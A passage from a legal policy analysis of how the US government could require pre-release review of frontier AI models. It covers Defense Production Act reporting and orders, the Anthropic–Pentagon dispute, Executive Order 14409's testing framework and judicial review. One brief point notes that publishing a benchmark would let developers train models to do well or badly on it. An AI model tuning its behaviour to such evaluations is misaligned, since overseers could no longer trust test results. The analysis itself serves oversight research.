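Section 705 lets the president require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, if doing so helps to administer the Act. The Commerce Department has mostly used the section to survey defence industries. Its last survey of the AI industry before 2023 was in 1994, according to LawAI.

Executive Order 14110 used the Act more ambitiously. It required reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters that had very fast connections between machines and a theoretical maximum speed of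 at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Running at 40% of that speed, a cluster would take about 29 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a report on the cluster could warn the government of a large training run before it began.

Developers had to report their training plans, their security, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had already done on subjects such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. A company that had done none had no results to report, so this requirement was weaker than a requirement to study the model.

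In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring a company to notify the department each quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations or planned one within six months. Commerce would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not change section 705, so another president could restore the reporting requirement.

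The six months' notice would have been very useful for a review, because officials could have asked about a model while its developer could still change the plans. But the developer could have started training whenever it liked, regardless of its answers. The public would have learned little, since section 705 keeps such information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

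The government could ask for more in a new order, including the alternatives a developer had considered. It is less clear that section 705 could make a company run new tests. Compiling a report always takes some new work, but a month of experiments with biologists goes far beyond filling in a survey.

### Whether the Act covers only production

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups questioned whether Biden's order was legal. One argument was that the Act concerns production, not restriction, and another was that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI considers both arguments legally dubious.

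The emergency argument is weaker, because neither section 705 nor Title I currently requires a declared emergency. The production argument is also weak against a reporting duty, because reporting does not restrict anything and section 705 expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

Congress has defined "national defense" broadly. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* notes that the definition now includes energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and emergency preparedness. It also includes protecting critical infrastructure, which can include computer systems. A question about whether a model could break into the electricity grid fits this definition easily, but one about whether it will replace office workers does not.

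A better version of the objection accepts the definition but points out that the information must still help administer the Act. In its 2024 proposal, Commerce argued that makers of military equipment were building AI models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were safe and reliable. This argument is convincing for a model the Pentagon might use, but less so for a consumer chatbot that might help someone make a pathogen, unless the government relies on the Act's references to homeland security and emergencies.

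Judges may also be somewhat suspicious. Earlier surveys covered an industry at one point in time, whereas Biden's order required reports indefinitely. LawAI quotes President George H. W. Bush's objection in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for economic intervention. Grabow mainly criticizes subsidies, but a judge with the same worry might read "national defense" narrowly.

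The production objection becomes much stronger if the government uses the Act to delay a model. An argument that answers the objection for a questionnaire does not show that the Act allows a licensing system.

### What the Pentagon could have ordered from Anthropic

A company that receives a priority-rated order under Title I must normally accept it and fill it before unrated work. Wilfully refusing such an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Orders are rated DO or DX, and DX orders take priority over DO orders. *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025) cites a government count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal 2018 to 2024, or about 360,000 a year.

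Hegseth threatened to use the Act when Anthropic would not drop its two remaining prohibitions on military uses of Claude. He never issued an order, so no court considered one. The legality of an order would have depended on what he demanded.

Title I plainly allows an order for the existing model on the existing terms. Such an order would have achieved nothing, because Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude on those terms.

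Whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to supply its existing model without the two prohibitions is a close question. Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic would have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Pentagon could have replied that Anthropic wrote a special policy for military work and gave up most of it during negotiations, so the policy was not regularly established. The regulation favours Anthropic slightly, but the statute contains no exception for a seller's terms, and Commerce could rewrite the regulation.

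The Pentagon's position would have been weaker if it had ordered a retrained model that refuses fewer requests. A supplier may also reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic did not sell that model. The government might have cited the rated contract for 30,000 ventilators that the health department placed in April 2020 with General Motors, which makes cars. But General Motors was already working with a ventilator company and did not fight the contract in court. Retraining would also have changed what Claude says, so Anthropic could have argued that the government was compelling speech.

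Title II of the Act would have been much better suited than Title I to obtaining a copy of a model's weights. It let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed it to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court had held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A court would be reluctant to read the old requisition power into Title I. Government lawyers could point out that the president may allocate materials, which the Act defines to include some technical information. Even if that argument succeeded, the government would probably have to pay for the weights, since the Supreme Court treats trade secrets as property.

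The Pentagon would have had trouble justifying any of these orders while threatening to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, because it would have had to argue both that the company's product was too risky to use and that the country's defence depended on getting it. Judge Lin later found that the measures the government took were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and Anthropic could have made the same argument against an order under the Act.

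### Ordering a safety review

The easiest way to get a review under Title I is to write safety tests into a rated contract for a model the government is buying. Developers can turn down ordinary government contracts, and using a rated contract would solve that big problem. But the review would cover only the model being bought, and the developer could reject an order for an unreleased model that it was not selling.

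The government could instead order the tests themselves. An outside company that sells model evaluations would have to put the government's order first, although it would still need access to the model. A developer given the same order could say that it doesn't sell evaluations. If it did comply, Section 707 would protect it from damages if the rated order made it late for other customers.

A rated order takes priority only over work that needs the same people or machines, so it wouldn't delay training much. Suppose a developer is about to train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, and the government orders safety tests that need 5,000 of those chips for 10 days. The tests would use 50,000 of the 9 million chip-days, so even with no spare chips, the developer would lose only the equivalent of half a day on the full cluster. After reporting the test results, it could continue training even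 if they were worrying.

To make training wait for a study, the government would have to use Title I much more aggressively. LawAI describes two possibilities. Officials could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met licensing requirements, or they could order companies that did not meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The statute partly supports this idea by letting the president allocate materials "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary for the national defence, but LawAI calls the approach unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. The government has rarely used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep scarce respirators, surgical masks and gloves in the country, but that order did not require anyone to meet a safety standard.

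Rationing chips would also require a formal finding. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this finding as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute requires it only when the president controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, as rationing chips would. The president would have to find that chips are scarce and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs can't be met otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI companies' demand for chips might well support the claim of scarcity. But the finding is about whether the military can get enough chips. An official who withheld chips from a developer until it finished a study would be using the power to address a lack of review rather than a shortage.

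### Subsidies and voluntary agreements

Title III of the Act covers loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. In October 2026 President Trump said he would use the Act to spend $150 million on petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). The government could offer similar support for AI hardware, and LawAI suggests attaching conditions that would help the government track or license AI.

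A company that didn't like the conditions could decline the money, as with any grant. The amounts are also small for this industry. Purchases and subsidies totaling more than $50 million for one industrial shortage normally need an act of Congress, while a chip factory can cost $20 billion. The amounts could grow, because the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for Defense Production Act work in fiscal 2027. That is more than double $13.1 billion, the Congressional Research Service's minimum figure for total appropriations since fiscal 2020.

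Section 708 is less forceful but may have wider coverage. If the president finds conditions that may directly threaten the national defence, the government can bring competitors together to write a voluntary agreement. The Attorney General must find that no option less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency completed such an agreement for making and distributing medical supplies during the pandemic.

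LawAI suggests that AI developers could use section 708 to share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, or pause or pace larger training runs. They could also each agree to study a model before training it and show the study to the government. A company facing an antitrust suit would have a defence if it proved that its conduct fell within the agreement's terms. The agreement could bring in all the leading developers before training, when a study is most useful. But the government couldn't make a developer join, and one that stayed out could take customers from those that waited.

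### Four expiry dates in fifteen months

Most of the Act is temporary. Its main powers expired on 30 September 2025. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025) restored them on 12 November and extended them to 30 January 2026. In December 2025, the annual defence law extended them to 30 September 2026.

The powers did not lapse again on that date because a stopgap funding bill moved their expiry to 11 December 2026. The new date appears in the bill's Senate text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

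Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that four sections of the Act have no expiry date. Section 104 restricts the use of the Act for wage and price controls and for chemical and biological warfare. Section 707 protects against damages, section 708 covers voluntary agreements, and section 721 is the basis for government screening of foreign investment. Of the powers that could support an AI review, only voluntary agreements are therefore certain to survive a lapse.

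Ramish and colleagues explain that companies must also carry out their existing rated contracts during a lapse, though agencies can't issue new ones or add a rating to an existing contract. Agencies can arguably place new rated orders under an umbrella contract that already has a rating. If the Pentagon had signed a five-year rated contract for model testing in August 2025, the testing could have continued through the lapse.

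The effect of a lapse on a reporting duty is less clear. Under its own wording, section 705 remains available for two years after the Act stops being in effect. But the expiry clause ends all of Title VII except three named sections, and section 705 isn't one of them. The government could argue that the two-year period would be pointless if section 705 ended with the rest of the title. A developer with a quarterly report due in October 2025 could have argued that section 705 had ended, and the lapse would have been over before a court decided the question.

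Lapses are rare and usually temporary. Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, and the only other lapse in the past 40 years lasted about ten months, from October 1990 to August 1991. But ten months is long enough for a developer to train and release a frontier model. Repeated short extensions also give companies that dislike a review regular chances to ask Congress to remove the power it relies on.

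### What the DPA Modernization Act would change

The DPA Modernization Act, a House bill, would extend the temporary powers to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August. In June, two House members proposed competing amendments to the annual defence bill. Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would add the whole modernisation package, while Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would only extend the powers to the new date.

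The biggest change for AI would be to Title I. The Congressional Research Service says the president could use Title I's priority power only to address a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency that the government had formally declared. Critics who said AI was not a national emergency would then have a statutory basis for their objection, at least for rated orders. The limit would not be very strict, because presidents keep many emergencies in force. An order for tests of a model's hacking skills could rely on the 2015 cyber emergency behind the proposed cloud rule. A threat like Hegseth's would be harder to defend, because it came from a dispute over contract terms.

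The bill would make Title III easier to use. Purchases and subsidies for one shortage could exceed $50 million without an act of Congress, and the Act's fund could carry over up to $2 billion in uncommitted money instead of $750 million. The bill would also emphasize public health more in the definition of national defence, which might help to justify asking what information about pathogens a model can provide.

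A five-year extension would last through several generations of models, so Commerce could run a reporting system without worrying about a lapse every few months. But a new president could still end the system. The reporting duty Biden imposed ended more than eight months before the Act lapsed, because his successor revoked the order that created it.

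## Using voluntary pre-release access agreements

The government needs legal authority to demand an unreleased model, but it can test one without that authority if the developer agrees. Police can likewise search a house without a warrant if the owner consents.

A voluntary agreement avoids most of the limits of the other triggers. It works for a model that only Americans build and use, and for a company with no federal contracts. A developer can agree to tests covering pathogens as well as hacking, and can do so before training starts. Biotechnology firms similarly sent their plans to NIH voluntarily in the 1980s. But the developer also has a say in the terms and can stop cooperating.

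### From testing agreements to Executive Order 14409

In August 2024 the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models for testing before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. In May 2026 Commerce also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

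President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but decided against it because he thought the draft might hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directed several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

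The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the partners get the model, which may happen before public release. Crowell & Moring and others instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

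Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. Ten days later, Commerce used export law to require a licence for two Anthropic models.

Crowell & Moring thinks the order goes further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry, because President Biden's order required reports and test results but not the models themselves. The comparison is fair, although Biden's order was compulsory.

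### The release of GPT-5.6

Before the framework existed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed how such an arrangement could work. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

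The officials were worried about hacking. In OpenAI's own tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI gave the government their names and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). In a memo to employees, Altman described a stronger role, saying the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had agreed to the process because this was the best route to a broad release within weeks, but that it did not want the process to become "the long-term default".

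CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a general release. OpenAI released the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official disputed the source's account, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

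### The unpublished framework

The White House said it finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House still decided not to publish the framework, and an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

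Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios that a covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either term (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). During the 30 days, the model would stay in high-security storage, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would share the review.

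Two reported details would make the framework much less useful as an advance review. Officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, so the tests would come after training and perhaps after months of internal use. The framework also leaves out open models, whose published weights are mostly outside export law too. The administration was considering adding open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

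The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. No public version seems to have appeared since.

On 29 September the administration also obtained promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to adopt internal safety controls, work with independent auditors and have a board-level committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Such an agreement also can't give competitors the antitrust defence that a section 708 agreement provides.

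In early December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The deadlines came out of a meeting with the White House's AI task force. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the task force's vice chairs, vowed in an October interview to use export controls and other executive tools to check AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

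### Whether the process is voluntary

Conner makes the fullest case against the administration in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do, because the export order against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview exactly two weeks after that order. Some conservatives and libertarians agree with Conner. Adam Thierer of R Street calls the process a "de facto licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, says the country has had an informal one since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April.

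The administration relies on the order's wording and on the fact that no official has formally forbidden OpenAI to release anything. The timing also gives it some support. Axios' source said OpenAI began working with the government on the GPT-5.6 release before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of an export order can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. A developer may also have its own reasons to let defenders use a model before attackers can.

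A refusal would be the best test of whether the agreements are voluntary, but no leading developer is known to have openly refused such a request. Michael's statement makes the administration's position much harder to defend, because a company that expects a penalty for refusing is not choosing freely. Conner's description therefore seems closer to how the process works in practice, although the administration is right that the order itself creates no licence.

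Developers may be worse off in one respect than they would be under real licensing, because a licence would let them show that they had permission. If the government never granted OpenAI permission, the company has none to cite should another official want GPT-5.6 withdrawn. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before its launch and still received an export order three days after the launch.

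### When a request becomes a threat

The Supreme Court has dealt with informal pressure mainly in cases about speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers often visited afterwards to ask what the distributors had done. The commission had no power to ban a book, and the state argued that the commission was only giving advice. The Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, because a distributor would not feel free to ignore the notices.

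*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator. After a school shooting in 2018, she urged insurers and banks to reconsider their links with gun groups. The National Rifle Association alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook unrelated violations at Lloyd's, the insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit proceed. It held that officials may criticise and persuade, but may not threaten people with government action in order to punish or suppress speech. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's power, the wording and tone of the message, whether the recipient saw it as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences.

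By those standards, there is a reasonable argument that developers face a threat. The two White House offices that approached OpenAI don't issue export licences, but Commerce does, and Lutnick was involved in the discussions. Michael's statement also mentioned a penalty, which the request to OpenAI did not, as far as anyone has reported. A developer that received a similar request now would therefore have a stronger case than OpenAI had in June.

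It is much harder to show that the government was trying to suppress speech. The officials in both cases disliked a message, whereas the officials who approached OpenAI were worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to computer networks. OpenAI could reply that the delay kept millions of people from reading the model's harmless answers. A court might accept that this raises a First Amendment question and still find that the security interest justified the 13-day delay.

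The two cases would fit far better if officials held back a model because of the political opinions in its output. Conner fears the administration could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. The cases would also fit if officials delayed a model to punish its developer for criticising them, which is close to what Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon.

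Even when speech isn't involved, pressure can be unlawful if officials threaten to use a power for a purpose the statute doesn't allow. One provision behind the June export letter depends on the risk of foreign military intelligence use, and a developer's refusal to join a voluntary programme is very weak evidence of that risk. If Commerce sent a letter to a company that had refused, the company could cite Michael's words as evidence of the real reason for the letter. It would be legally safer for officials to warn that they would ask Congress for a licensing law.

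### Looking for a federal act

NEPA almost certainly doesn't cover the harms in question. A NEPA-style review would still need a government decision to trigger it, and the process includes a few candidates.

The NSA Director's designation is the clearest candidate for a federal action, because a federal official applies a government standard to a particular model and reaches a conclusion. But the designation doesn't change the developer's legal position, since the developer can still release the model the next day.

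The choice of partners gives the government more influence, especially if it approves each customer individually. A court that followed the Eighth Circuit's reasoning in *Winnebago* would probably call this a practical veto rather than legal control, because OpenAI was legally free to ignore the government's views. It also matters who made the decision, because NEPA binds federal agencies, and the government-wide rules in force until recently excluded the president and the White House staff who assist him.

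The government's agreement to a model's general release would be the most valuable decision to review, but the White House denies making such decisions, and if that is true, there is nothing to review. If Conner is right, officials are deciding, without clear authority from Congress, which models companies may release. A court would then be more likely to stop them than to order them to write a study first.

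A president could avoid this problem by attaching the review to the designation. An amended order could bar the NSA Director from completing a designation until an agency had published an unclassified summary of the tests, the safeguards and the options for release, including delaying it. This wouldn't require a new law, and it wouldn't matter that the designation has no legal force. The summary would cover only cyber capabilities unless the president also widened the benchmark.

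Developers would still have to agree to take part, and publicity would give some of them a reason not to. Publicity might do little additional harm to companies such as OpenAI, which already publishes some of its own test results when it launches a model. It would do more harm to a developer with worse results.

### Secret rules and public ones

| | NEPA | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the rules? | Anyone | The order is public, but only some companies have seen the framework |
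| What triggers a full review? | Reasonably foreseeable significant environmental effects | A classified cyber threshold |
| How long does it take? | Up to one year for an assessment or two for an impact statement | Up to 30 days |
| What must the government publish? | The study | Nothing about individual models |
| Can outsiders take part? | Yes, by commenting on an impact statement | Only by invitation |
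| Can anyone sue over a poor review? | Yes, within limits | The order creates no right to do so |

Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers would learn which skills the government most fears. A detailed report on an unreleased model could also help someone steal or misuse it. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive information about many models could become targets.

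These reasons don't apply to the framework's general rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. NEPA offers a model, because agencies must consider the effects of secret projects even when they can't publish the results.

Secrecy can also reduce participation. Semafor reported that companies that officials haven't briefed may not volunteer because they know too little about the process. Competitors who attend the briefings can plan their releases around the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) gives this as a reason to think the secrecy favours large companies.

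The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from developers. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both changes would be fairly easy to make and would leave the final decisions with the government. The public would learn who can get early access and why, but wouldn't see what the government found in any particular model.

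## Checking whether courts could enforce or strike down a trigger

Officials might promise a review of frontier models and then skip it, and nobody would have the right to sue. Or they might carry out a strict review, and a developer might persuade a judge that no statute allowed it. The same trigger can have both problems, because the rules on who may sue favour developers over the public.

### Suing over a missing review

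Challengers bring NEPA claims under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 because NEPA itself does not give anyone a right to sue, as the Supreme Court explained in *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990). The APA lets people harmed by an agency's action ask a federal court to review it. The court can normally cancel an action that is unlawful or badly reasoned, and it can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires.

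The action must be final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. An Army Corps permit meets that test, but the NSA Director's designation of a covered frontier model probably doesn't, because it doesn't change the developer's legal rights.

Challengers also need standing, which means a concrete injury that the government's conduct caused and that a court can remedy. The Supreme Court relaxes this rule a little when an agency skips a required study. For example, the Court said in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that someone living beside the site of a proposed dam can sue over a missing impact statement without proving that the statement would have stopped the dam, but people living at the other end of the country can't.

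It is hard to say who would have standing to sue over what a model can do. A data centre's neighbours can sue over noise and water, but those injuries are unrelated to the model's capabilities. A hospital that fears an AI-assisted attack would have to show that the harm was "certainly impending". The Supreme Court applied that test in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) to lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance, and they lost. The hospital would probably lose too, since its case depends on what unknown criminals will do. After an attack, it would have a clear injury, but it would be too late for an advance review to help.

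Customers who lose access to a model have much better standing. Legion, which challenged the June export order, claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). But these customers want less review, as do many developers.

Outsiders can't usually enforce a government contract either. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a California county could not sue drug companies for allegedly overcharging its clinics in breach of their agreements with the federal government. The same reasoning would probably stop a member of the public from enforcing a review clause in a federal contract or lease. A losing bidder would have a better chance. If an agency required a study from every bidder and then excused the winner, a losing bidder could protest, and the Court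 of Federal Claims could halt the contract.

### The export exemption

Export licensing is the hardest of these powers to challenge. *Administrative procedure* (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts Commerce's export-control work from the APA's rules on public comment and judicial review, except in some penalty cases. Neither a developer nor someone who thought the rule too weak could use the APA to challenge a licensing rule for AI models.

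A challenger could still claim that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal power. Judge Millett (2022) explained in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* that such a claim is hard to win. Commerce had accused FedEx of 53 violations for shipping aircraft parts and equipment without the required licences, and FedEx paid $500,000 to settle. It then sued, arguing that Commerce could not punish a carrier that didn't know a shipment was illegal. The D.C. Circuit ruled against FedEx. To win, a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition; an ordinary mistake in reading the statute isn't enough.

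Less than two weeks later, the same court applied this test to a Xinjiang spinning mill that Commerce had put on its list of restricted companies over forced labour. The mill's owner pointed out that the section creating the list mentions goals such as controlling weapons and terrorism, but not human rights. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, replied that Commerce may also take "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the statute, unless the law prohibits it. Human rights are among the statute's other goals, and nothing clearly prohibited the listing.

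These decisions weaken the best argument against the June letter. The Harvard Law Review essay makes a strong case that access to a chatbot is not an export, but under this test Commerce could misread the word "export" and still win. A developer would do better to rely on section 4817's limit on controlling informational materials, which is closer to a clear prohibition.

*Changji* also makes it harder for the public to enforce a review. The court doubted that anyone could use an ultra vires claim to make an agency follow its own regulations. If Commerce changed its licensing rules to require an AI study and then granted a licence without one, the public would probably have no case, and the developer would have no reason to sue.

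In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, the Supreme Court (2025) confirmed that ultra vires claims rarely succeed. Fasken, a company with oil and gas wells in West Texas, had commented on the draft impact statement for a nuclear waste storage site, but the NRC had refused to admit it as a party to the licensing case. The Court held that commenting did not give Fasken a right to sue, since only parties may challenge these licences. It also rejected the company's ultra vires claim, calling such claims "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Farah (2025) reports in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* that at least two legal experts think the decision may also make presidential actions harder to challenge.

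The exemption is part of the 2018 export statute. After an older export law lapsed, Commerce kept its regulations in force under IEEPA. The D.C. Circuit (2010) treated APA review as available during that period, and Commerce did not argue that any exception applied. A cloud rule under IEEPA would therefore be easier to challenge than an export rule with the same effect.

A judge who did review an order like the June letter might have little written evidence to examine. Maldonado writes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the government presented its evidence verbally. Maldonado wants developers to get written notice, time to respond and a way to appeal. Commerce could adopt these protections itself, which would give a court a written record.

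### The Defense Production Act and the president

The Defense Production Act's exemption is narrower. Section 4559, the U.S. Code's *Public participation in rulemaking* provision, exempts the Act's regulations from the APA's procedural rules but doesn't mention the APA's chapter on judicial review. Until 1992, the section excluded functions under the Act from almost all of the APA. The change suggests a developer could now ask a court to cancel a reporting rule. Section 4559 also has its own requirements, including written replies to public comments and a comment period of at least 30 days, though an agency can postpone these for an urgent temporary rule.

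The government could respond that the Act leaves so much to the president's judgement that a court has no standard to apply. That argument is fairly strong for a decision about what the military needs, but much weaker on whether section 705 lets Commerce demand new safety tests, because that is an ordinary question about what a statute means.

The APA does not cover the president's own decisions. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House of Representatives because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas. The Supreme Court held that the department's report was not final, because the president still had to send the results to Congress. The president's step was final, but the president is not an "agency" under the APA.

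Under *Franklin*, if Commerce only recommended whether to approve a model and the president decided, nobody could challenge either of them under the APA. If Commerce made the final decision, the APA would apply unless another statute excluded it. Similarly, if an executive order required the NSA to publish a summary of its tests and the NSA didn't, the president could insist on compliance, but outsiders probably couldn't.

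Courts can still stop officials from carrying out an unlawful presidential order. In *Reich*, employers used this route to defeat President Clinton's rule on replacing strikers, even though they brought no APA claim. But in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing a naval shipyard, the Supreme Court held that judges may not review how a president uses discretion granted by statute.

Courts can usually hear constitutional claims even where Congress has restricted other suits. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims although the statute ruled out ordinary judicial review of the dismissal. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic rested largely on constitutional claims. Such claims don't help someone who wants more government review of AI, because the Constitution does not require the government to study AI.

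### When an old power becomes a general AI review

Suppose Commerce used an old statute to make every frontier developer study its models and wait for approval before release. A developer would invoke the major questions doctrine, as Legion did, and argue that Congress had never clearly given Commerce such an important power.

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency could set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", and it read those words as allowing it to shift the country's electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three. The words could arguably support it, but the Court objected that the agency had found a sweeping new power in a little-used section and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programmes.

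A general AI review would look much the same. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the June order an unprecedented use of export law. Just Security argued more narrowly that only the order's breadth was new. Even LawAI, which looked for every plausible power, thought the government should rarely license a transformative technology "by executive fiat without any congressional input".

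Cost would matter too. Commerce expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover at most 15 developers. If each spent $5 million on a study, the total would be $75 million, far less than the billions of dollars at stake in *West Virginia*. A power to block releases could affect far more money, since a single developer's sales can run to billions of dollars a quarter. A duty to study models is therefore much less vulnerable under the doctrine than a licensing requirement.

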